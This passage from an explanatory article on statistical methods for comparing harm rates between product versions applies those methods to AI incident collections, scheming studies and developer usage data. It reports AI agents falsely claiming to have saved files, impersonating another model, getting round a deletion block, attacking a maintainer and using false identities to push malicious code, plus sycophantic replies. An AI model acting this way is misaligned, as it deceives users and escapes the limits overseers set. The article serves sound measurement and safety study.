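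3. Draw the case-mix factor, with a median of 2.45 and a range of 1.5 to 4. If 10% of A's sessions are high-risk and such use is ten times as dangerous, this means that between 21% and 73% of B's sessions are high-risk.
4. Draw a chance error for the ratio of 276 to 19 reports. On the logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is √(1/276 + 1/19) = 0.237.
5. Calculate the rate ratio, and repeat all the steps 100,000 times.

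The fourth step matters because the result should reflect both chance and uncertainty about the biases. *Sensitivity analysis for contamination in egocentric-network randomized trials with interference* (2026) outlines the same combination for trials in social networks.

All four distributions here are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of each quantity follows a bell curve. For distributions of this shape, a formula gives the result that a long simulation would approach:

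| Errors allowed for | Median rate ratio, B to A | 95% range | Probability that B is more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance and use | 4.84 | 2.6 to 9.0 | Over 99% |
| Chance, use and reporting | 2.42 | 0.96 to 6.1 | 97% |
| Chance, use and case mix | 1.98 | 0.90 to 4.3 | 95% |
| All four | 0.99 | 0.35 to 2.8 | 49% |

An analyst who checked reporting and case mix separately would find B probably more harmful both times. When the calculation includes both, the probability that B is more harmful is close to 50%. Wijesuriya and colleagues warn against checking sources of error one at a time because the errors may reinforce or offset each other.

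### Where the ranges come from

The ranges cannot be estimated from the reports and have to come from other data, a validation sample, earlier research or expert opinion. For a product like this one, the use ratio might come from users who share their activity data, the reporting ratio from comparing reports with injuries in insurance records, and the case-mix factor from a survey of users' tasks. The ranges in the example are invented and happen to centre on or near the true values, which is why the median is so close to 1. A real analyst cannot be sure that the ranges are centred this well, and should write them down before seeing the result.

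The verdict can depend heavily on one assumption. If the analyst believed B's reporting probability was between 1 and 2 times A's, instead of between 1 and 4 times, the same reports would give a median rate ratio of 1.40, and the probability that B is more harmful would rise from 49% to 78%.

The reporting range contributes 44% of the variance in the full simulation, case mix 22%, chance 20% and use 15%. Measuring how readily each version's users report would therefore be the most valuable next step. Waiting for more reports would reduce the uncertainty only slightly, because even with an unlimited number in the same proportions, the 95% range would run from 0.39 to 2.5.

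In the draws above, the errors are also independent of each other. If publicity about B both attracted people with risky tasks and encouraged them to report, the reporting ratio and the case-mix factor would tend to be high together. With a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms, the range would widen to 0.30–3.3.

### Repeated looks and many events

Reports on a new version arrive continuously, and an analyst who tests for a difference every month risks a false alarm each time. Suppose the versions have the same harm rate, there is no bias, and a single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Ten tests at evenly spaced points in the growing data then have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

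In 1977, the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed a correction that uses the same stricter p-value threshold at every look. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. For ten looks, it has to be below about 0.0106 instead of 0.05 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. Equivalently, the analyst replaces the 1.96 in the interval formula with 2.555, and the interval around the ROR of 2.42 becomes 1.18 to 4.98. The analyst has to fix the number of looks in advance, which the betting test that Dai and colleagues applied to vaccine reports does not require.

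Testing many kinds of harm raises the same problem. If A and B are equal in every respect and an analyst compares them on 100 kinds of harm, about five will appear to differ between the versions by chance. The shrinkage that drug safety specialists apply to small counts reduces the number of false alarms, but Fusaroli and colleagues point out that it does not formally control the error rate.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the events it flags. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.05. With 20 events, the thresholds are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and so on. The analyst flags the event with the last p-value below its threshold and all events ranked before it. If the three smallest p-values are 0.0017, 0.004 and 0.03 and the rest are above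 0.05, the procedure flags the first two events. If the tests are independent, no more than 5% of the flags should be false on average.

"False" here means due to chance. The ROR of 2.42 has a p-value of 0.0017, which passes both corrections, although case mix accounts for the whole difference. Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist at Grenoble Alpes University Hospital, described a more obvious case in Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025). A paper had linked sildenafil to pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the lungs' arteries), which doctors prescribe sildenafil to treat.

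### When reports justify action without a rate

Suppose five hospitals report that an infusion pump running new software gave a second full dose when the clocks went back an hour. The manufacturer sets a pump's clock back on a test bench and reproduces the error. It can then warn hospitals and correct the software without knowing how many pumps are in use or what share of such accidents hospitals report.

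*New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* contrasts case-by-case review, which assesses whether the product harmed a particular person, with statistical analysis of many reports. Four features can make a few cases convincing: a distinctive failure, close timing between use and harm, recurrence when the person uses the product again, and a confirmed mechanism.

Distinctiveness and timing are stronger evidence together, because a rare event seldom follows use closely by coincidence. Suppose a condition normally strikes one person in a million per day, and five people report it within an hour of starting a session with version B. Version B has had 3,000,000 sessions, which gives 3,000,000 such hours. At the normal rate of one case per 24,000,000 hours, we would expect 0.125 coincidences, and the chance of five or more is about one in four million. If B had had ten times as many sessions,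 we would expect 1.25, and the chance would still be slightly below 1%. A rough upper limit on use is therefore enough here. Under-reporting doesn't weaken the argument, since five true reports mean at least five cases.

The calculation assumes that the reports are genuine and that B's users are not unusually prone to the condition. It also exaggerates the evidence if the analyst noticed the cluster first and then chose the one-hour limit to fit it. It would fail for headaches, which are so common that thousands would follow sessions by coincidence.

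Recurrence is useful because it compares the same person with and without the product. The harm stops when they stop using the product and returns when they start again, which drug safety specialists call a positive dechallenge and rechallenge. This pattern is less convincing for symptoms that come and go anyway, or that people may feel because they expect them, as with the thyroxine tablets. Deliberately repeating a serious injury would be unethical, but engineers can often rerun the same input through software without exposing anyone to harm.

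A confirmed mechanism shows that the version can cause the harm, but not how often it does. That is enough reason to repair a fault or warn users. Deciding whether to withdraw the version also requires comparing its harm rate with that of older versions, because its users may return to one with a more frequent fault.

### What READUS-PV requires

Published disproportionality analyses often omit what a reader would need to judge them. Hammad and colleagues cite a review of 100 such studies, in which 78% lacked clear definitions of the cases, reactions or comparators, and 32% gave no threshold for a signal. In 2024 a panel of 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators responded with READUS-PV, a guideline of 14 items, plus four for the abstract. Fusaroli and colleagues explain the items, which include these:

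| Part of the article | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Title and introduction | The words "disproportionality analysis", the database, the product and event, and why this method suits the question |
| Methods | The handling of duplicates and missing data, the definitions of products and events, the comparator, the thresholds and every sensitivity analysis |
| Results | The reports excluded at each step, the counts in the two-by-two table, the expected number of reports, and all ratios with their intervals |
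| Discussion | The specific biases, and a statement that the analysis alone cannot prove causation or measure incidence |
| Declarations | Funding, conflicts of interest, the availability of data and code, and any protocol |

The guideline also advises against using disproportionality alone to compare risks between drugs, and against treating a lower-than-expected number of reports as evidence of protection. An ROR of 0.6 for a new version against the old one would therefore not be enough to show that the new version is safer.

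*Post-Marketing Safety Profile of Mirikizumab*, a study of a drug for inflammatory bowel disease, follows the guideline and reports four preplanned sensitivity analyses. It restricted the reports to patients with ulcerative colitis, split them by age, split them by sex, and looked at reporting trends by quarter. These checks are sensible and clearly described, but they examine possible distortions separately. In the running example, B still looked worse after separate checks, until the simulation combined the distortions.

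### Does better reporting help?

In 2025, Hammad and colleagues welcomed READUS-PV but argued that an analysis can mislead even when it is well reported. Early studies had suggested that SGLT2 inhibitors, the diabetes drugs discussed above, increased acute kidney injury, while later research suggested that they may protect against it. Publishing every count and every line of code would not have removed the bias from the early studies. A researcher comparing versions A and B could complete the whole READUS-PV checklist and still report the misleading figure of 2.42.

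*The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2024), written by the developers of the READUS-PV reporting guideline, says that the guideline does not tell researchers how to conduct an analysis. It may improve designs indirectly by making researchers think about each item beforehand. It is still uncertain whether the guideline improves reporting. *Reporting of the harms from randomized controlled trials for psoriasis* found no significant overall improvement in reporting after the publication of CONSORT Harms 2022, a comparable guideline for trials, and significantly fewer trials stated who had assessed the adverse events.

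The sharper disagreement is about what researchers should publish at all. Hammad and colleagues want regulators to lead a group that would limit which parts of signal detection become public, because unconfirmed signals may frighten patients away from useful drugs. All four worked for the drug company Takeda, and drug companies have an interest in fewer public warnings about their products. But the concern is not only commercial, since *The Rising Misuse of Pharmacovigilance Reporting Systems* (2025), a preprint by Khouri and other drug safety specialists, also warns of unfounded alarm.

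The number of published studies searching the FDA's drug database for safety signals rose from around 100 in 2021 to 600 in 2024, according to Retraction Watch. Journals have begun to restrict these studies. In May 2025, the publisher Frontiers began requiring independent validation of studies based on health datasets. In July, the journal *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* stopped accepting unsolicited studies that search the FDA database for safety signals.

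Requiring validation seems better than a ban, which also blocks good work. Khouri himself pointed to an analysis that found a possible link between the diabetes drug pioglitazone and bladder cancer. Further studies supported the link, and regulators changed the drug's label.

### Three verdicts

An analyst needs evidence from outside the report counts to accept a difference as real, even when its interval is narrow, or to reject it as false, even when there are many possible biases. Cutroneo and colleagues similarly rule out ranking risks with disproportionality unless there are sufficient data on drug use or, for vaccines, known background rates. Without such evidence, the analyst should call the comparison undecidable and name the measurement that would settle it.

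| Verdict | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | A difference that remains under every defensible set of ranges for the errors, preferably confirmed by data that do not depend on voluntary reports | Reports per prescription and insurance claims both showed far more harm from cerivastatin than from other statins |
| Explained by bias | A measured error large enough to produce the difference, and a ratio close to 1 after correcting for it | When reports on A and B state the kind of use, stratification lowers the ROR to 1.0, although its interval still allows some difference |
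| Undecidable | Defensible ranges for the errors that allow either version to be the more harmful | When reports on A and B do not state the kind of use, the simulation gives a rate ratio anywhere from 0.35 to 2.8 |

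## Public incident reports about AI model versions

To compare AI models with these methods, an analyst needs reports that identify the model version, along with some measure of how much people used that version. The main public collections identify the version only some of the time, and none of them include usage data.

### What the collections record

The AI Incident Database numbers each incident and links it to news reports. By September 2026 it had reached incident 1,697, in which a Californian police officer reportedly used Flock Safety's licence-plate readers to track a woman and her partners. The headline names the system but not its version, which hardly matters for this kind of misuse. The version matters a great deal when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but a journalist covering such a case may know only that the product was ChatGPT.

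The OECD's monitor also starts from news articles, and a language model writes the summaries. One entry from summer 2026, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, lists the industry, the people affected, the type of harm and the system's task, but no model or version. This one entry covers more than 300 incidents because it is based on a news story about another organisation's monthly count. The generated summary describes the harms as "direct and significant", but according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the organisation that counted the incidents stressed that most caused no significant harm.

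METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* names the model version in many of its cases. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, lists 44 incidents in which AI agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. An agent is a program that lets a model carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Of the 44 incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which describe the company's tests of new models. Claude Mythos Preview accounts for 13 of these, Claude Opus 4.7 for 7 and Claude Opus 4.6 for 1.

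The counts depend on how many episodes Anthropic chose to describe in each card, and in how much detail, so they don't show that Mythos Preview misbehaves 13 times as often as Opus 4.6. A developer that writes more openly about its newest model will make that model look worse. Another 18 cases come from METR's own tests, in which METR judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating and kept the ones that looked most interesting after a quick review. Of the last five cases, three come from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

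### Legal reporting duties

The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, and a Code of Practice sets out the details for developers who sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the Code, signatories must report an incident to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The report must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause, but the listed contents don't include how much the model was used.

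Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. The office is due to publish yearly summaries from 2027, but these will combine and anonymise the reports, so they are unlikely to allow a comparison of versions. In October 2026, three US agencies published practices for "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent breaches the limits on its task without being told to. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that these practices are voluntary and mainly concern training and testing.

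### The study of posts on X

Users sometimes post screenshots on X when an AI agent misbehaves. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London collected such posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, funded the project. The researchers looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 twice told a user that it had saved their files to disk when it had not, and the user lost the data.

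| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the keywords and included an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a fast, cheap language model judged possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 for the strength of the evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The paper's summary describes the 183,420 posts as transcripts, but the cheap model had only flagged them as possible evidence and had instructions to include borderline cases. A score of 5 means that the post shows a transcript or screenshot and that scheming, or something close to it, is a more plausible explanation than an ordinary malfunction. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so raising the threshold from 5 to 6 would have left 182. In the only incident that scored 8, an agent offered code to a widely used software library and,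 when the maintainer rejected it, published a blog post attacking him.

Removing duplicates took three rounds, two automatic and one by hand. One story about an agent that deleted a user's emails accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. The software also mistakenly merged six posts about Claude deleting data that described six different events, including the deletion of a mobile app's directory in December and a Downloads folder in March. The researchers separated these posts, but they checked only groups of three or more, so some errors probably remain in the smaller groups.

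The rise over the five months was steep. The table compares the first 32 days with the last 32.

| | 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 9 February to 12 March 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 |
| Possibly relevant posts | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 |
| Negative posts about AI in general | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 |

### What dividing by posts removes

Shaffer Shane and colleagues worried that the rise might only reflect more talk about scheming, so they divided the incidents by the posts on the subject:

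**(319 ÷ 53,449) ÷ (65 ÷ 31,159) = 2.86**

The paper gives a similar figure, 2.94. Dividing by negative posts about AI gives a larger ratio, 3.51 in the paper and 3.87 from the totals above. Incidents still rose in a regression that adjusted for both kinds of post. They grew by about 47% a month without the adjustment and, based on the coefficient in the paper, by roughly 27% with it. Either increase is very unlikely to be due to chance.

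The posts serve as a reference event. A general surge of attention should raise incidents and posts alike, so it cancels out of the ratio. But the ratio would still rise if people also became more inclined to attach a convincing screenshot, because a larger share of posts would then score 5 or more. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

The number of posts about scheming need not follow growth in the use of agents, because most people who post about scheming are not reporting something that happened in their own session. Suppose that people ran twice as many agent sessions in the last month as in the first, and that harder tasks made each session 1.45 times as likely to go wrong. There would then be 2.9 times as many incidents, even if no model had become more inclined to scheme. The study has no data comparable to the user counts that Mengesha and colleagues used to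 estimate chatbot use.

A changing mix of models could have the same effect. If one model causes ten times as many incidents per session as another, and its share of all sessions grows from 10% to 40%, overall incidents per session rise by a factor of 2.42, even though neither model has changed. The arithmetic is the same as for versions A and B, with two models in place of two kinds of use.

The dates don't help separate these explanations. The paper lists nine models that four developers released between November 2025 and March 2026, as well as OpenClaw, a free program that lets people run agents on their own computers. Because the releases were so close together and older models were still in use, an analyst can't attribute a rise to one release based on when the rise began.

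### Could the posts compare models?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to list every model that a post mentioned or showed, so they may have the data for a breakdown by model. They don't publish one, and they state that their method cannot determine how models compare in their propensity to scheme.

The model names in the posts would also make it harder to attribute faults to the right model. In one incident, a user asked an agent running on Kimi to start Claude Opus. The agent failed, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours. A post about this names both models. Before the agent confessed, the user would have blamed any fault on Opus.

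The choice of judge matters too. The researchers tested nine models on 52 posts and chose Opus 4.6 because it agreed best with two human experts. Its agreement with them, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.77, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. That is reassuring about the total. It doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was equally strict with posts about Claude and posts about its competitors, which is what a comparison between them would need. (METR similarly used Claude Opus 4.7 to grade the severity of its incidents, seven of which came from Opus 4.7's own system card.)

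The scoring rule may also treat old and new versions differently. When in doubt, the judge had to classify a case as a mundane error, but the paper points out that incompetence becomes a less plausible explanation as models improve. If an old model deletes the wrong folder, the judge may attribute it to a misunderstood instruction, but give a better model a 5 for doing the same. The second case would then enter the count, and the newer version would look worse for identical behaviour.

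The study is also limited by who posts on X. The site attracts programmers and AI enthusiasts, and employees often can't share what happens at work, so a model that companies use internally will have fewer reports than one that hobbyists run at home. Some screenshots may be fake, although shared chat links are much harder to forge. Some incidents rest mainly on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its answer.

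Critics of earlier scheming research, whom Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite at length, objected that it often collected anecdotes instead of testing hypotheses, and that it confused what a model can do with what it tends to do. Their study looks at real use instead of laboratory tests, which answers the complaint that the tests were artificial. But this does little to reduce the reliance on anecdotes, since nobody records the sessions in which an agent could have schemed and didn't. An expert who commented on the study for Common Dreams expected hyperbolic marketing to push people towards "riskier and riskier real-world use cases". If so, incidents would increase even with unchanged models, because more of the uses would be risky.

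The study is stronger as evidence that certain behaviour occurs at all. One genuine case of an agent getting round a block on deleting files shows that this can happen outside a laboratory, however many other agents respected the block.

### The counts for summer 2026

The Centre has continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory. It counted 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 so far that year, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). Headlines correctly reported that the count nearly doubled in July but left out the earlier months.

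| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |

If the Observatory still counts incidents as the study did, they were about as frequent in July as in late winter, and unusually infrequent in June. The yearly total also suggests this. If it runs to the end of July, January to May averaged 240 incidents a month, well above June. The Russian article *Число сообщений о «взбесившихся ИИ-агентах» почти удвоилось за месяц* (2026) reports a statement from the Centre that the last two months had the highest frequency of incidents since the analysis began, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The Centre may have changed its method, or the last two months may include August. Until that is clear, combining the two series into one trend would be unjustified.

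News also broke in July that hundreds of AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Such publicity can lead people to report more incidents, and a simple check would be to compare the number of incidents before and after the story broke. The same article notes that the figures depend on how widespread the tools are, how active their users are and how willing those users are to report problems. Eastern Eye adds that software developers posted most of the year's cases, and that the Observatory thinks it is missing many others.

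The number of other incidents is unknown, but companies' internal figures suggest there are many. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) relays a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had overstepped acceptable bounds. These incidents may differ in kind from the Observatory's, and many may have occurred in tests.

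### A check against compulsory reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check how closely news-based incident reports match a fuller record. California requires companies testing the cars to report every collision within ten days and the miles driven each year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these collision reports with the AI Incident Database in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. Their colleague Simon Mylius had also worked on the study of X, and another, Sean McGregor, belongs to the organisation behind the database, so they had no obvious wish to discredit such sources.

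They used each source separately to sort months into six phases, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion", according to the level of incidents and the recent trend. The two sources put 15.3% of months in the same phase. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%, given how often each source used each phase. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

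**kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12. When the team shifted the news-based series to allow for delays in the news, the correlation rose to at most 0.20, with a shift of two months. The team also looked for abrupt changes in the level of incidents. They found five in the collision reports and three in the news-based incidents, only two of which matched.

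(The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, although the dates it states, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.)

The agreement is poor partly because so few incidents made the news. The database had none in 46 of the 85 months, while the official record had at least one in every month. In the remaining 39 months, the sources agreed 13 times, against about 8 expected by chance, which is somewhat better but still not reliable. The two sources also cover different events. Companies must report even minor collisions, such as a scraped bumper, that newspapers would not mention, and the database includes crashes outside California. The result therefore shows that news-based incidents are a poor substitute for a count of all collisions. They might do better for deaths and serious injuries, which the test did not examine separately.

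From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents reported in the news barely changed, while incidents per million miles fell by about 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that incidents continued because the cars drove more, not because they became more dangerous. But the fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so it is safer to say only that the data show no increase in incidents per mile.

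As a remedy, the team proposes having experts interpret the incidents. From the news reports, they identified three turning points: Waymo's first Californian incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's exit after an accident in October 2023. Two of these matched important changes in the collision data. This is a plausible use of the reports but a weak test, because the people making the judgments already knew what had happened. A fairer test would give the reports to experts who had not seen the collision data.

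No official record of deepfake use exists, so the team estimated use from the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They halved each bookmark's weight every two years and used Google searches to adjust for public attention. This corrects for more than the X study does because it includes proxies for both use and attention. But bookmarks don't show how often anyone ran the software.

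### Two waves of complaints

Sometimes so many users complain about a model at once that its developer investigates. The developer's later account can show which parts of the complaints were correct.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Within days, users were posting examples of the chatbot flattering them and praising obviously bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In early May it said that it had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' ratings in ChatGPT, and that together these had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Results from its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

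A year later, programmers complained that Claude had become worse, especially in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On 23 April 2026 Anthropic traced the problem to three changes it had made to the product since early March. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to write less, which made the code worse. The changes did not affect customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface. Anthropic's own tests had at first failed to reproduce the problems users described.

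In both cases, users correctly reported that something had changed before the developer's tests showed it. Their reports were less reliable about what had changed. Many Claude users suspected the model itself, but the faults were in the settings and software around it. An analyst who grouped complaints by model name would have missed both episodes, since GPT-4o kept its name after its update and the Claude models kept theirs.

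GPT-4o was the easier case because one update reached ChatGPT's users at nearly the same time and produced one recognisable fault. Withdrawing the update was also a kind of dechallenge, because people could see whether the flattery stopped. Anthropic's three changes began and ended on different dates and affected different sessions. One user might notice forgetfulness in late March and another poor code in mid-April, while a third might notice nothing. Together, their complaints looked like a vague general decline and were hard to distinguish from a rumour.

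Complaints from Anthropic's direct customers could have helped to separate the effect of the faulty changes from that of publicity. These customers used the same models without the faulty changes, like the region that stays on version A when another region switches. If they had complained about a decline as often as other users, publicity would have been the likelier cause. An analyst would also need to know how many complaints usually arrive in a month when nothing has changed, for the same reason that Hoffman and colleagues compared real drug alerts with sham ones.

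The two waves of posts don't show what share of GPT-4o's replies were too flattering, what share of Claude Code sessions went wrong, or how many people were harmed. Even a full count of the posts would not support a claim that one company's fault was worse than the other's.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

Incident counts without a denominator can't show which model has the higher harm rate, even when the counts don't depend on voluntary reports. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described a cybersecurity test in which AI agents went beyond their task and acted against real projects and people online. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. He refused, and the Institute found no resulting harm.

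Eurasia Review reports that the actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, but warns against treating this as a failure rate for products on sale. The Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. That is a sensible way to find out what agents can do, but it does not show how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

Comparing the two models requires the number of runs for each. Suppose that they shared all 122 runs between them:

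| Runs, Mythos 5 | Runs, GPT-5.6 Sol | Actions per 100 runs, Mythos 5 | Actions per 100 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 61 | 27.9 | 3.3 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 22 | 17.0 | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| 109 | 13 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 1.0 |

Mythos 5 took 8.5 times as many unsanctioned actions per run if the runs were split evenly, but the rates were equal if it had 109 of the runs.

Even if the runs were split evenly between the models, the result is less decisive than it looks, because the 19 actions came from 10 runs, so some runs contained several. An agent that has begun to attack a project may take three or four further steps towards the same end, and these are not independent evidence. It is safer to count runs with at least one action. If GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, the comparison is 9 runs in 61 against 1 in 61, with a p-value of 0.02. If they came from two runs, it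 is 8 against 2, with a p-value of 0.09. The Institute's logs should settle both questions, and the Institute, unlike an analyst of posts on X, can repeat the test with the same task, the same safeguards and an equal number of runs for each model.

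## Developers' feedback and usage records for AI model versions

An outside analyst starts with complaints and has to estimate how much people used each version. The developer's records can show which version answered, when, and what the user had asked for. The developer can count each version's sessions and check a random sample of conversations for harm. This doesn't depend on users noticing harm or deciding to report it, so the reporting probability doesn't affect the measured harm rate. The developer still has to find the harmful conversations among millions, and people may use the versions for different things.

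### A random week of conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, drew about 1.5 million conversations at random from one week of consumer use of Claude.ai, 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma led the study while at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't fit their own values. They call this disempowerment potential, and rated three forms of it as none, mild, moderate or severe:

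| Form | Example | Moderate or severe | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's belief in a plot against them | 0.48% | 0.076% |
| Value judgment distortion | A user lets Claude decide who is right in a family quarrel | 0.53% | About 0.05% |
| Action distortion | A user sends a partner messages that Claude wrote, word for word | 0.88% | About 0.02% |

The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some form, compared with roughly 5% on health and under 1% on software, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations. (A chart that Anthropic published with its summary of the study puts relationships nearer 9.5%.)

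Some conversations showed signs of actual harm, not just the potential for it. About 0.048% showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% showed signs that the user had acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it. These are probably underestimates, because someone who later regrets following the guidance may never tell Claude.

The researchers don't publish rates by model, although their sample would allow some comparisons. About 0.076% of the sampled conversations, or roughly 1,140, have severe reality distortion potential. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled 62% of conversations that week and Claude Opus 4.5 handled 13%, so if their rates were equal, they would have about 707 and 143 of these cases. That is enough to estimate the ratio of their rates to within about 20%. Sonnet 4.5's predecessor, Sonnet 4, handled only 0.56% of conversations and would have about six cases, too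 few for a useful comparison of the two versions.

### Errors in automated counts

Sharma and colleagues used language models to filter 1.5 million conversations and rate those that remained. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as routine programming, and kept 110,233, or 7.35%. Opus 4.5 then rated those. In a test on 50 conversations that people had also rated, Opus 4.5 chose the same level in 74% of ratings and was at most one level off in 96%. In a separate test, the filtering step wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential or related warning signs, such as a user in crisis.

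If a classifier misses the same share of cases for both versions, the misses cancel out of the rate ratio, as equal under-reporting would. False alarms don't cancel:

**measured rate = (true rate × share of real cases found) + ((1 − true rate) × share of harmless conversations flagged)**

Suppose the true harm rates are 0.10% for an old version and 0.05% for a new one, and the classifier finds 90% of real cases but wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless conversations. The measured rates are then 0.190% and 0.145%, so the new version appears to cause 24% less harm, although the true reduction is 50%. The measured reduction is smaller because false alarms make up more than half of the flags for both versions.

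A test on 50 conversations cannot show whether false alarms are that rare, because even if it produced none, the true share could be as high as 6%. Discarding irrelevant conversations first should help, though the researchers did not measure by how much. A better check is to have people read a few hundred flagged conversations from each version and count the real cases. To protect users' privacy, nobody read the conversations in the random sample.

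Classifier errors that differ between versions are worse. In severe cases, Claude often confirmed users' beliefs with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". If a new version confirmed false beliefs as often as the old one but in a calmer tone, and the classifier found 60% of its cases and 90% of the old version's, the new version's measured rate would be a third lower even though the true rates were equal.

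### The rise in user feedback

One week of data can't show a trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. To study changes over time, Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. They applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 of these conversations from late 2024 to late 2025.

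The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The timing roughly matched the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers nevertheless decline to blame the new models, partly because the rise continued over several months instead of coming all at once. (That argument is not conclusive, since a gradual rise could also occur if users moved to the new models gradually. Separate series for each model would be a better test.)

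Their other reasons concern the users. Conversations on high-risk subjects became more common, and that alone can raise the overall rate. Suppose that 8% of conversations about relationships and 1% of all others have disempowerment potential, and that relationships grow from 5% to 10% of use:

**before: (0.05 × 8%) + (0.95 × 1%) = 1.35%**

**after: (0.10 × 8%) + (0.90 × 1%) = 1.70%**

The overall rate rises by about a quarter even though the model is unchanged. But a shift between subjects can't fully explain the feedback data, because rates also rose within the high-risk subjects. The users in these conversations also seemed more vulnerable than before. They may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started to rate their conversations.

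A better model can also raise the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential, because people have fewer other problems to report. For example, 1,000 rated conversations might include 50 with disempowerment potential, 600 about basic failures such as broken code, and 350 about other things. If a new model halves the basic failures, 700 rated conversations remain, and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to 7.1%. Version B's reporting odds ratio rose for the same reason when its improved sign-in software halved the number of frozen screens.

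The rated conversations appear to be unusual. The first screening step kept 21.6% of a set of 5,000 rated conversations, but only 7.35% of the random sample. This gap would not affect the trend if it had stayed constant, but nobody measured it in more than one period. A developer could track it by classifying a fresh random sample every week and keeping only the counts.

The ratings would be a poor measure of this harm. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for it, so an analyst who treated each thumbs down as a harm report might prefer the version that flattered its users more. Approval fell below average only when users showed signs of regretting a judgment or action.

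Anthropic adds that flattery and excessive agreement have declined from one generation of its models to the next. The feedback series rose even though agreeing with users was the most common way Claude distorted reality. Both findings can be true if users changed or if different users gave feedback, which is another reason not to judge Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 by the rise.

### Rates for four versions of GPT-5

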